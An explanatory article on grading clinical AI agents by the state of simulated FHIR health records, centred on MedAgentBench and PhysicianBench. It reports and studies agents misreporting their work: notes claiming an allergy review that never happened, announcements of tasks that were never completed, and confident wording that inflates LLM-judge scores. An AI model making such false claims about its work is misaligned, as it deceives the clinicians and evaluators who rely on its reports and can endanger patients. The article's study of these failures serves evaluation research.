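# State-based grading of clinical AI agents in simulated FHIR health records

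## What does it mean to grade a clinical agent by the record?

State-based grading scores an AI agent by the requests it sent and the data it left behind in a software environment, not by the agent's own account of its work. In medicine, the environment is usually a simulated electronic health record (EHR), the software and database where a hospital keeps patients' data and clinicians place orders. The agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to the simulated EHR so that it can look up results and place orders. A task might be to check a patient's potassium level and order replacement potassium if it is low. A grading program then checks whether the agent completed the task.

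### The record as data

Hospitals run EHR software from different vendors, so they need a common standard for exchanging records. Health Level Seven International (HL7) developed that standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) (Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues, 2025, *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*). Under FHIR, a patient's chart is a collection of typed entries called resources. An Observation holds a lab result or a blood pressure, a Condition holds a diagnosis, an AllergyIntolerance holds a recorded allergy, and a MedicationRequest holds a drug order. Each resource is a short document of named fields, with references to other resources, so *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the chart as a graph, in which a lab result points to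 its patient and perhaps to the hospital visit that produced it.

A short order for an antibiotic looks like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Amoxicillin 500 mg capsule" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1042" },
  "dosageInstruction": [
    { "text": "One capsule by mouth three times a day for 5 days" }
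  ],
  "note": [ { "text": "Allergies reviewed, none relevant." } ]
}
```

The HL7 specification *Resource MedicationRequest* requires only four of these elements: the status, the intent, the medication and the subject (the patient). The dose is optional, so an order without one is still valid FHIR. The status can also be "draft" and the intent can be "proposal", and setting `doNotPerform` to true turns the entry into an instruction *not* to give the drug. A grader that accepts any MedicationRequest naming amoxicillin could therefore count an instruction not to give amoxicillin as a prescription for it. Even a proper order shows only that somebody ordered the drug. FHIR uses a separate resource, MedicationAdministration, to record that a patient received it.

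Programs read and write these resources through web requests. For example, the read request `GET /AllergyIntolerance?patient=1042` retrieves every recorded allergy for patient 1042, and the server returns a bundle of zero or more entries. An empty bundle does not prove that the patient has no allergies. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* distinguishes an explicit entry for "no known allergy" from a chart in which nobody recorded allergies or asked about them.

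A program creates a FHIR resource by sending a POST request with the content of the new entry, called the payload. If the server accepts the payload, it assigns an identifier and returns the code 201, "Created". Under HL7's rules, the server returns 400 if the payload is invalid and 422 if it breaks one of the server's own rules. FHIR has other requests for updating and deleting resources. It also allows searches by POST, so the HTTP verb alone does not always show whether a request was meant to change the record.

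### The agent's loop

The agent starts with an instruction and a list of tools, which are functions it can call, such as "search allergies" or "create medication order". When it makes a call, a surrounding program forwards the request to the FHIR server and adds the response to the conversation. The agent then chooses its next call based on the conversation so far. The loop ends when the agent gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. In MedAgentBench, the 2025 benchmark by Jiang, Black and colleagues, the agent can choose only GET, POST or finish in each round.

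A careful agent asked to prescribe an oral antibiotic for a chest infection would read the patient's diagnoses, current drugs and allergy list, POST an order, and then write the doctor a line or two.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, write this loop down formally, and a simplified version of their notation is enough to define the graders. Call the record state at the start *s*₀. The agent makes calls *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and receives responses *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ. Each call takes the record from one state to the next by a fixed rule *T*:

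*s*ₜ = *T*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

A successful write changes the state, but *T*(*s*, *a*) = *s* when *a* is a read. The run ends with a final answer *y* and the record in state *s*ₙ. The agent sees only the responses to its queries, never all of *s*, much as a clinician knows only the parts of the chart they have opened.

### What a grader can test

A grader can examine the final answer *y*, the full transcript (instruction, calls, responses, any visible reasoning and *y*), the payloads the agent sent, the log of its calls, or the record after the agent finishes. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes its main distinction between the transcript and the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

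The usual grader for free text is an LLM judge, a language model that marks the answer or transcript against a written rubric. State-based grading uses ordinary code instead, and each test returns pass (1) or fail (0).

| Check | What it takes in | A test for the antibiotic task |
|---|---|---|
| Request check | The payloads *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ of the agent's POST requests | Did the agent send an order for the right patient, drug and dose? |
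| State check | The final state *s*ₙ, ideally compared with *s*₀ | Does the record now hold one new, active order for that drug? |
| Log check | The calls *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, in order | Did the agent read the allergy list before it sent the order? |

The request check and the state check can disagree. A payload may be correct but never enter the record, because the server rejected it or the benchmark never passed it on. HL7 also permits a server to return 201 when it has only matched the request to an existing entry, and acknowledges that some systems cannot store a resource exactly as submitted. Only a query after the run shows what the record holds. Some PhysicianBench graders run such a query, checking the FHIR server for the expected order once the agent has finished. The comparison with *s*₀ also matters, because if the chart already held an active amoxicillin order, a test of *s*ₙ alone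 could pass an agent that had done nothing.

Neither a state check nor a request check can establish that the agent looked something up. If two runs differ only in that the agent sends a GET for the allergy list in one of them, both have the same *s*ₙ and the same payloads, because a read does not change the state. Any state check or request check must therefore give both runs the same verdict. (A server might write its own access log into the record, but a test of that log would be a log check.) The log check does tell the runs apart, although a GET in the log shows only that the agent asked for the list, not that it considered the contents.

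An evaluation can combine different kinds of grader. Anthropic's example for a refund agent uses a state check (the refund has gone through), a check on tool calls (the agent called the identity-verification tool) and an LLM rubric for tone. Verifying identity before issuing a refund is like reading the allergy list before prescribing an antibiotic.

### "Allergies reviewed, none relevant"

Now suppose the agent doesn't read the chart before it POSTs the order shown above with its note. It finishes with the message "Amoxicillin prescribed. Allergies reviewed, none relevant." Suppose also that the chart's only allergy entry is for latex, so "none relevant" happens to be true.

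A grader that reads only the final answer has good reason to pass it, since the drug is reasonable and the sentence is what a careful doctor would write. An LLM judge with the whole transcript could notice that the agent never searched for allergies, but only if it looks for the call and does not take the sentence as evidence. The request check passes because the patient, drug and dose are right, and the state check passes because the order is in the record. An added test for a documented allergy review would also pass, because the agent wrote in the `note` field that it had done one. Only the log check fails the run, because the log contains one POST and no GET for AllergyIntolerance.

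If the recorded allergy were to penicillin instead of latex, the same single POST would put a dangerous order into the record, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. A state check that compares the new order with the allergy list would catch this error. But it would detect only the bad result, not the agent's carelessness, which was the same in both cases.

Documentation gaming here means stating in a note or an answer that a safety check was done when it was not. The closest general definition comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a study of agents that had to review sets of files. They count an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This criterion applies regardless of the agent's intent and of whether the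 delivered work is correct, and the same holds for documentation gaming. An agent may write a false statement simply because medical notes so often contain the phrase, and this still counts, although "gaming" usually implies a plan to deceive. The latex patient also counts just as much as the penicillin patient, because the definition does not depend on whether the work is correct. An agent that skips the allergy list and says nothing about allergies is just as careless, but it has not gamed the documentation. Smyth and colleagues also distinguish silence about a gap from an explicit false claim, although they class both as misleading.

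In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies a related fault that needs a different check. He calls it false success, where the agent announces a completed task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. If the agent reports "Amoxicillin prescribed" and the record contains no order, a state check exposes the false success. But an agent can also report "Allergies reviewed" with no read in the log and still place a good order. The latex run is a case of what other researchers have called "corrupt success", in which the end state earns a pass although the agent bypassed a required step or made up a communication. Advani distinguishes such cases from his own.

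Clinical software already in use produces similar sentences, even with no benchmark to game. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors in three deployed AI scribes, which draft consultation notes. It advises the signing clinician to check whether the note asserts an allergy status that the consultation never established. It also warns of plans recorded as done, such as a heart tracing that had not yet been booked. The census counted 46 findings in two clusters of this kind and graded 44 of them critical, but the count is rough because its panel verified this class of finding less often than any other.

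### Why researchers stopped relying on the text

Most earlier medical tests of language models posed exam questions or held simulated consultations, and they graded text because the models produced nothing else. Grading text still makes sense for pure look-up tasks. Knorr and colleagues, for example, train an agent to answer questions about FHIR charts, and their LLM judge marks only the final answer against a known one. Once an agent can place orders, its closing message may misreport what it did. Benchmarks for customer-service agents were already scoring the database when the studies below measured how badly the text can mislead a reader.

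Advani asked five LLM judges to tell false successes from real ones in runs from simulated airline, retail and telecom help desks, where code had already established whether each task succeeded. He tried five prompting methods, including a checklist and a version with the agent's own words removed, and also tested the judges with the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The judges relied on confident closing language, giving runs that contained it completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher regardless of the actual outcome. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 on the same runs, so the text does carry some signal. But the classifier was trained on labels based partly on the database, so someone had to check the database state first.

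*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports an experiment closer to deliberate manipulation. One of two web-browsing agents was instructed to reason in confident language and play down any problems. The two agents succeeded at nearly the same rate, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 or 22.9 percentage points, depending on the judge. Because the instructions could also have changed the agent's actions, the researchers then held the actions fixed and varied only the reasoning.

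This evidence is a reason not to trust an agent's account of its own work, but it does not show that an LLM judge is useless. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge could generally identify runs in which the agent claimed success without completing the task. One agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, and the judge, which had a specific criterion and access to the tool call, found no attachment. The same study describes a run that a simple state check could wrongly pass. An agent said it could see a confirmed travel reservation when it had not looked at the page, then created two real calendar entries marked "confirmed". A query for those entries would have succeeded, but like the allergy note inside the antibiotic order, they recorded a claim the agent had no support for.

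## How does MedAgentBench grade an agent?

Jiang, Black and colleagues posted MedAgentBench as a preprint in January 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it later that year. It was the first benchmark to test LLM agents on clinical tasks in a FHIR record, and much of the later work on grading such agents extends or criticizes it. Its grader inspects the orders that an agent sends. It cannot check whether those orders are in the record afterwards, because the benchmark never stores them.

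### The tasks and the record

Physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which fall into ten families of 30. Each family repeats the same job with different patients. Two later studies describe the families in detail. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) audits the benchmark, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reruns its tasks to see whether an agent places the same order each time.

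| Family | Task | What the agent should produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a patient's record number from a name and date of birth | An answer |
| 2 | Give a patient's age | An answer |
| 3 | Record a blood pressure reading | An Observation |
| 4 | Report the magnesium level from the last 24 hours | An answer |
| 5 | Replace magnesium if the last level is recent and low | A drug order, or no order |
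| 6 | Average the glucose readings of the last 24 hours | An answer |
| 7 | Report the most recent glucose reading | An answer |
| 8 | Refer a patient to orthopaedic surgery | A ServiceRequest |
| 9 | Replace potassium if it is low, and book a follow-up test | A drug order and a ServiceRequest, or no order |
| 10 | Report the last HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and repeat the test if it is over a year old | An answer, with or without a ServiceRequest |

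A ServiceRequest is the FHIR resource for ordering a test, a procedure or a referral. Families 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 make up the 150 query tasks, which need only an answer. The other five make up the 150 action tasks. Families 3 and 8 always require a write, but in families 5, 9 and 10 the right response depends on the chart. Each of these conditional families has an action branch, where the agent should place an order, and a no-action branch, where it should not.

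In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in MedAgentBench runs to test which graders would detect them, and found that only three of the original 300 tasks require a medication order. Mantravadi and colleagues label many more of the magnesium and potassium tasks "action-required", but they also use that label for look-ups such as a patient's age, so it does not show how many tasks require a drug order.

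The record comes from about 100 real Stanford patients, with identities removed and dates shifted. It holds 785,207 entries on a HAPI FHIR server, a widely used open-source implementation of the standard. Bellibatlu and colleagues unpacked the server and counted 695 Patient resources. The tasks name 98 of these, and searches have to filter out the rest. About 72% of all entries are Observations, so much of the work in these tasks is picking the right lab result from a long list.

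### Orders that never reach the server

The harness, the program between the model and the server, gives the model the task, some context such as the current time and the relevant codes, and a description of nine FHIR functions. The model writes each GET or POST request as plain text and ends with the word FINISH and a list of answers. It has at most eight rounds.

The harness forwards each GET to the server but never a POST. For a POST, it checks that the payload parses as JSON (the text format of the order in the previous section) and replies that the request succeeded, so the record does not change.

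Jiang and colleagues disclose this in their paper and explain that a stored order would change the chart for later tasks. Someone would then have to reset the server, which takes around 90 seconds to start. Restarting it after each of the 150 action tasks would add about 3.75 hours to a benchmark run.

Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in 1,000 runs with two small models. The agents sent 189 ServiceRequest payloads, but the server still held no ServiceRequests at the end.

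In the earlier notation, *T*(*s*, *a*) = *s* now holds for writes as well as reads, so *s*ₙ = *s*₀ in every run. A state check would give the same result whether the agent placed a correct order, placed a dangerous one or did nothing. MedAgentBench has to use request checks because the requests are the only record of an order.

The original MedAgentBench grader reads the starting state of the chart to work out what the agent should have ordered, then checks for that order among the agent's requests. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for agents that learn from their failures, describes MedAgentBench and its variants as scoring agents against "ground-truth FHIR state". For the original benchmark, this is true only of the starting state.

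The success message therefore means only that the payload was readable JSON. FHIR servers have a separate address for each type of resource, so a referral belongs at `/fhir/ServiceRequest`, not at the bare `/fhir/` root. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical payload to both addresses on the benchmark's own server software. The server returned 201 and created the referral at the proper address, but returned 400 and created nothing at the root. Inside the benchmark, an agent gets the same success message for either address.

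This does not seem to inflate scores, since none of the 251 passing runs in that study had posted to an address that the server would reject. But an agent that posts to such an address doesn't get the error message a real server would return, so it has no cue to correct the mistake. An agent that double-checks its work is also worse off than it would be in a hospital. If it searches for the order it has just placed, it finds nothing, even though the harness reported success.

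The shortcut does make the benchmark easy to run, because every task starts from the same chart, the tasks can run in any order, and nobody has to undo an agent's mistakes.

### From the requests to a verdict

For a query task, the grader compares the list in the agent's FINISH message with a reference answer. For an action task, it applies a rule written by hand for that task family and queries the server itself to find out what the patient needed. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues rebuilt the agent and later extended the benchmark. Their paper, *MedAgentBench v2*, reports that these grading functions request up to 5,000 entries at a time, whereas they had limited their own agent to 200. It warns that some of the agent's failures may come from data that only the grader could see.

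Write *E*(*s*₀) for the set of orders that the rule derives from the starting chart, *P* for the set of payloads the agent sent, and *A*(*s*₀) for the acceptable final answers. The verdict is then

*V* = 1 if *P* matches *E*(*s*₀) and *y* is in *A*(*s*₀), and *V* = 0 otherwise.

"Matches" means agreement in the fields that the rule tests. On the no-action branch, *E*(*s*₀) is empty, so any order should fail the run. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the verdict in three of the five action families depends only on the requests, not on the agent's answer.

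MedAgentBench gives no partial credit. An agent that calculates the right dose but attaches the wrong drug code scores the same as one that never opened the chart. The agent also gets only one attempt at each task (pass@1), because, Jiang and colleagues argue, one incorrect action can have serious consequences for a patient. The overall score is the share of the 300 tasks the agent passes.

### A patient with low potassium

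Family 9 shows the whole procedure. The instruction is to check the patient's most recent potassium level, to order replacement potassium if the level is low, and to pair that order with a blood test at 8 am the next day. The threshold is 3.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), and the dosing rule is 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below it. For a level *K* under the threshold,

dose = (3.5 − *K*) / 0.1 × 10 mEq.

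Suppose patient 1042 has a level of 2.8. The deficit is 0.7, which is seven steps of 0.1, so the dose is 70 mEq.

A correct run can take four of the eight rounds. The agent starts with `GET /fhir/Observation?patient=1042&code=K`, where K is the record's local code for potassium, and picks the latest result from the response. It then posts the drug order to `/fhir/MedicationRequest`:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
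  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1042" },
  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13T10:15:00+00:00",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [ { "code": "40032-917-01" } ]
  },
  "dosageInstruction": [
    {
      "route": "oral",
      "doseAndRate": [
        { "doseQuantity": { "value": 70, "unit": "mEq" } }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Next it posts the follow-up test to `/fhir/ServiceRequest`:

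```json
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1042" },
  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13T10:15:00+00:00",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "2823-3" } ] },
  "occurrenceDateTime": "2023-11-14T08:00:00+00:00"
}
```

It closes with `FINISH([2.8])`, which reports the level it found.

The code in the first payload is from the National Drug Code (NDC), the US catalogue of drug products, and the code in the second is from LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests. Both codes appear in a plan that Chen and colleagues' agent wrote for this family. The layout follows orders that *MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) prints from agents working on its own extra tasks. The payloads above are shortened. A full order would also name the catalogue each code comes from and might include a priority.

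If the level were 4.2 instead, the correct run would contain the same GET but no POST. Agents often got this branch wrong, partly because of how the task is worded. In the plan that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the agent includes the morning test whether or not the potassium is low, because it read the sentence about pairing as a separate instruction. The grader treats the test as part of the conditional order, so a run that follows this plan fails when the patient's potassium is normal. Chen and colleagues concede that a person could plausibly make the same mistake.

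Family 10 has a similar gap. Its instruction covers an HbA1c result more than a year old but not a chart with no result. An agent could reasonably treat the missing test as overdue, or decide that the condition for ordering has not been met. Chen and colleagues' agent learned from a failed run that it should place the order. In both families, the grader accepts only one of the two readings the instruction allows.

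### Which fields the grader tests

Ghafouri's experiment gives the broadest evidence on this. Ghafouri took runs that had passed both the original grader and a stricter program that checks each step, introduced one error into a copy of each, and ran the copies through the unmodified original grader.

| Change to a correct run | Copies | Rejected by the original grader |
|---|---|---|
| A call uses another patient's identifier | 60 | 100% |
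| Drug dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 100% |
| A valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% |
| Order placed when the lab result rules it out, or left out when the result calls for it | 60 | 100% |
| Required order deleted, though the run still reports it as done | 60 | 100% |
| Agent's text cites a value that contradicts the chart | 60 | 100% |
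| Lab look-up deleted, order left in place | 38 | 0% |

The grade therefore depends on the patient, dose, unit and code, and on whether an order is present. Ghafouri also made another 60 copies with harmless changes, either fields in a different order or an extra zero after a number, and all of them passed.

The medication results come from a small sample. The original tasks had so few drug orders that Ghafouri added 15 potassium and magnesium tasks for other patients, and a script instead of an agent produced 32 of the 34 correct medication runs. Using a script matters little for a grader that looks at the payload, since it would treat the same order the same way whoever wrote it. A more serious limit is that the dose errors were large. The grader fails a dose of 700 mEq, but that is a tenfold error and doesn't show how the grader would treat 60 or 80 mEq. Mantravadi and colleagues come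 closer to answering this, because they had to calculate the potassium dose from the level in the chart with the formula above to generate runs that would pass.

Ghafouri did not change any order's status, intent or free-text note, so the experiment does not show how an order marked "draft", or one whose note contains a false statement about allergies, would be graded. Chen and colleagues report that the graders for their own, later tasks do check the resource type, status, intent and patient reference.

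Mantravadi and colleagues ran into a further test in the magnesium and potassium families, where the drug's route has to be a plain word such as "oral" or "IV", as in the payload above. The FHIR standard defines the route as a structured object that can hold a code, and the naloxone order in Wang and colleagues' paper uses that form. The original task text did not mention the plain-word requirement, so agents that followed the standard failed these tasks systematically. A server that strictly enforces the standard could also reject an order that passes the grader, but this would go unnoticed in MedAgentBench because the order never reaches the server.

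The last row of the table reflects the limit described earlier, that request checks don't show whether the agent looked anything up. An agent is unlikely to order exactly 70 mEq without reading the chart, but one that skips the chart and orders nothing will often be right, because most patients in these families need no drug.

### The first results

Jiang and colleagues tested twelve models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, passed 209 of the 300 tasks (69.67%). It passed 128 of the 150 query tasks (85.33%) and 81 of the 150 action tasks (54.00%).

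The action score also counts tasks where the model was right to order nothing, so it differs from the share of orders the model placed correctly. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a large gap between the two in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which passed 46% of its potassium runs at one setting and 40% at another without placing a single potassium order. Mantravadi and colleagues have since measured how much of the score an agent can get by doing nothing.

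Difficulty rose with the number of steps, and the models struggled with the tasks rated "hard", which take three or more. Chen and colleagues place families 5, 6, 9 and 10 in this group. In the conditional families (5, 9 and 10), an agent has to find the right result, compare it with a threshold or a date, and build the order without a mistake in any tested field. Family 6 involves no order, but the agent must collect a day of glucose readings and average them. Results on this family improved markedly when Chen and colleagues gave the agent a calculator.

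Many failures were technical rather than medical. In the original design the model had to write each web request itself, and Chen and colleagues found that this often produced malformed requests or badly encoded search terms. Sometimes the agent did everything else right but returned a number as text or left out a required field. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe referrals that failed to parse and that the agent sent again with the same error.

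Newer models can still fail because of formatting. When Mantravadi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their corrected version of the benchmark with the original harness, it scored 27.6%. The harness rejected 443 of the model's 554 responses because of their format. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 74.2% in the same test. The gap reflects how well each model followed the harness's text format and is weak evidence of which one handles a chart better.

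One recurring format error can lower an agent's score by 10 percentage points, because each family holds 30 nearly identical tasks. In the same 2026 test, GPT-5.5 passed all 30 tasks that ask for a patient's age, and Mistral Large passed none. Working out an age from a date of birth is easy, so Mistral Large's failures look like one repeated fault rather than 30 separate reasoning errors.

The scores from early 2025 are now a historical baseline. Chen and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-4.1 with new prompts and ready-made tools instead of handwritten requests, passed 91% of the original tasks. It passed 98% once it could keep notes on its failures.

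## What changes when orders are actually stored?

Chen and colleagues' agent reached 98% on MedAgentBench, but the chart never changed during a run because the agent's orders were not stored. Storing orders changes the run as well as the grading. The server can reject an order, and the agent can look up what it has just ordered and build on it.

### What a request check leaves out

A request check cannot establish that a server would have accepted the order. This matters for the small models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested. They ran each task five times with identical inputs and compared where the orders went. At the more random of two settings, the address changed between runs in 8 of the 20 tasks where Qwen3-4B ordered anything, and in 12 of 43 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some runs sent the order to the proper address and others to the bare root, where a live server would have rejected it.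 Agents with ready-made ordering tools don't write addresses themselves, so this fault is mostly limited to the original MedAgentBench design.

The number of requests an agent sends can also differ from the number of orders stored. Suppose an agent orders potassium, misreads the reply and sends the same order again. A plain server would store two orders, and the patient could get a double dose. But HL7 defines a "conditional create", in which the sender attaches a search to the POST. If the search finds one matching entry, the server ignores the POST and returns 200. If it finds several, the server creates nothing and returns 412. Two identical POSTs can therefore leave one order or two, and the only way to tell is to query the record.

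Some steps need the result of an earlier write. For example, an agent that places a referral and then books the appointment for it needs the identifier that the server gave the referral. The appointment tool in PhysicianBench has an argument for this identifier. MedAgentBench creates no referral, so the agent has no identifier to use. In the earlier notation, the response *o*ₜ should depend on the agent's previous writes through the state *s*ₜ₋₁, but in MedAgentBench it cannot.

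### Discontinuing a heparin order

One of the 300 new tasks in Chen and colleagues' MedAgentBench v2 shows that a request can look correct without producing a correct record. The agent has to find duplicate orders for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and discontinue the older one. Chen and colleagues report that their agent failed because it did not recognize that it was expected to issue a MedicationRequest for the same drug with the status "cancelled" or "completed". They attribute this to the agent's unfamiliarity with how health records represent actions.

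Under FHIR's rules, however, the expected POST leaves the older heparin order unchanged. According to HL7, a POST creates a new resource at an address the server chooses, and the server must ignore any identifier in the payload. Changing an existing order requires either a PUT to the order's address, which replaces its whole content, or a PATCH, which changes only selected fields.

Call the older order `h1` and the newer one `h2`. On a server that stores writes, the two approaches give different charts:

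| Entry | At the start | After a POST with status "cancelled" | After a PUT to `h1` with status "stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h1`, older heparin order | active | active | stopped |
| `h2`, newer heparin order | active | active | active |
| `h3`, new entry | none | cancelled | none |

After the POST, a search for active heparin orders still returns two, so the duplicate the agent was supposed to remove is still there. The chart also now contains a cancelled order that nobody placed.

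*Order Lifecycle Management*, a draft guide from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which publishes rules for connecting health software, describes the same procedure as the PUT column. A prescriber cancels an order by changing its status to "cancelled" if nobody has acted on it yet, or to "stopped" if somebody has. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2026), part of a draft of the next FHIR release, bases that choice on whether the patient has had a dose, and reserves "completed" for orders where everything requested has happened. If the patient had already received some heparin under the older order, "stopped" would be correct. "Completed", which Chen and colleagues also mention, would wrongly record that the patient had received the full course.

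HL7's FHIR standard has a field, `priorPrescription`, for naming the order that a new one replaces. But filling in this field does not close the earlier order, and IHE says the prescriber should still set that order's status to "stopped" or "cancelled". Deleting `h1` would not be a good substitute, because under HL7's default reading a deletion removes the record of the order and implies nothing about the order in the real world.

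A request check can still be useful here, because an agent that sends the expected payload has understood that a heparin order should end. But the check may not show which order, since both are for heparin and a new entry with "the same medication" identifies the older one only if the dose or another field differs.

The agent could not have made the correct change in any case, because it had tools to search for and create medication orders but not to update them. The same limitation affects a second task, where the agent had to discontinue drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm. Chen and colleagues report that it cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed another that named the drug only in free text. Even the "cancelled" order would have stayed active on a real server, because the agent could not update it.

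Storing the orders would not by itself fix the heparin task, because a state check for a cancelled heparin order would find `h3` and pass the run. The check would have to test the clinical goal, which is that `h2` is active and `h1` is not, and the agent would need a tool that can produce that state.

### PhysicianBench

Liu and colleagues released PhysicianBench in May 2026 to verify an agent's actions in the record after the agent carries them out. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the chart and writes back with advice. The team started with 185 candidate cases and kept those that needed at least two separate reasoning steps and several kinds of chart data. The final set covers 21 specialties, with 34 tasks on working up a problem or estimating risk, 27 on treatment planning, 26 on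 prescribing and 13 on interpreting results.

A language model helped draft the task materials, and 11 physicians reviewed them. Each review took about 20 minutes, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average. Eight of the reviewers work in internal medicine, so they reviewed many tasks outside their specialty. The reviewers' job was to check that the task and its grading matched the original specialist's answer, rather than to form a fresh opinion.

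The team altered real charts by shifting dates, adding noise to lab values, rewriting the notes, and randomly removing some diagnoses and drugs while adding plausible but irrelevant ones. The last change stops an agent from guessing the target condition from the pattern of diagnoses and drugs in the record. It could also have left a chart that no longer matched its reference answer, so the reviewers compared the two.

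#### A new server for every attempt

PhysicianBench avoids MedAgentBench's reset problem by running each attempt in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software with its own FHIR server and one patient's record already loaded. The agent writes its orders to that record, the graders query it, and the system then deletes the container. The published results cover 12 models, each run three times on 100 tasks, which makes 3,600 containers.

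The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create entries (medication orders, service requests, appointments and messages), and one writes a file, usually the note or plan the task calls for. The tools return the created entry after a successful write and an error message after a failed one, so the agent can react to either. It can take up to 100 turns, and Liu and colleagues report an average of 27 tool calls per task.

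The benchmark has no tool for searching allergies, which limits the safety checks it can test. It also has no update tool, so the heparin problem remains. Nine of the prescribing tasks involve adjusting a drug regimen. To raise a dose in one of them, an agent can add a second order, but it cannot close the first.

#### Code, hybrid and LLM-judge graders

Each task has five to nine checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks, and a task passes only if every checkpoint passes. Liu and colleagues sort the checkpoints into data retrieval, clinical reasoning, action execution and documentation, and grade them in three ways.

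Code graders are the state checks. After the run, they query the server for an entry that matches the requirements, such as a drug name, a dose range and a frequency. If *t*₀ is the start time given in the task, the test amounts to

*V* = 1 if *s*ₙ contains an entry *r* with date(*r*) > *t*₀ that meets the requirements, and *V* = 0 otherwise.

The date condition replaces a full comparison between *s*ₙ and *s*₀, and it prevents an agent from passing because of an older order. However, the filter also prevents the grader from seeing what happened to older entries. In a dose adjustment, the grader would pass an agent that placed the new order but left the old one active. Checking that a matching entry exists also does not detect extra orders.

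Hybrid graders handle answers that have one correct value but no fixed format. One example is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A program calculates the score from the patient's age, sex and coded diagnoses. A language model then finds the score in the agent's text, and code compares the two numbers. The language model only has to find a number, a much narrower task than judging whether a treatment plan is sound.

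LLM-judge graders are used for that broader job. Each has a rubric that lists the required clinical points, the correct values from the chart, a sequence of checks and the thresholds for pass, partial and fail. A rubric for a note might require accurate lab results, reasons specific to the patient and no unsafe recommendations.

The mix of the three graders affects how much of the score depends on the record. In a sample task on Liu and colleagues' project page, a patient with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol, reports feeling worse on her current medication. Of the task's six checkpoints, code grades one (whether the agent placed a cardiology referral), a hybrid grader handles data retrieval, and an LLM judge grades the other four. If this mix is typical, most of the PhysicianBench score still comes from a language model reading text.

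Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints in the run that Liu and colleagues reproduce. It made 44 tool calls and opened a note stating that the patient had the secondary form of the disease, caused by steroid eye drops and opioids. It then wrote a plan for the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that patients with the secondary form don't need and that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. A state check can't detect this error because a recommendation in a text file doesn't create a medication order. Only the judge can catch it, using a rubric that lists fludrocortisone as unsafe in this case.

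The same run failed the data retrieval checkpoint because the agent fetched the relevant diagnosis code but never included it in its written output. In this case, the checkpoint tested what the agent wrote as well as what it looked up. The agent also named the cardiology referral in its plan but never placed it, which the code grader did catch.

### The PhysicianBench scores

Liu and colleagues ran every model three times on every task. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks passed across the three runs, and pass^3 is the share passed in all three.

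| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open model) | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 17.0% | 5.0% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3.0% | 30.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 16.7 |

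The project's leaderboard lists only the paper's 12 models. The scores therefore cover the models of spring 2026 and probably understate what the best current ones can do.

Because a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, GPT-5.5 can fail more than half of the tasks while getting most of the individual steps right. A task has 6.7 checkpoints on average. If an agent passed each one independently with probability *p*, it would complete about *p*^6.7 of the tasks, and a score of 46.3% would correspond to *p* ≈ 0.89. The real share of passed checkpoints is probably lower, because failures cluster. A wrong diagnosis, for example, tends to make the treatment plan and the note wrong too.

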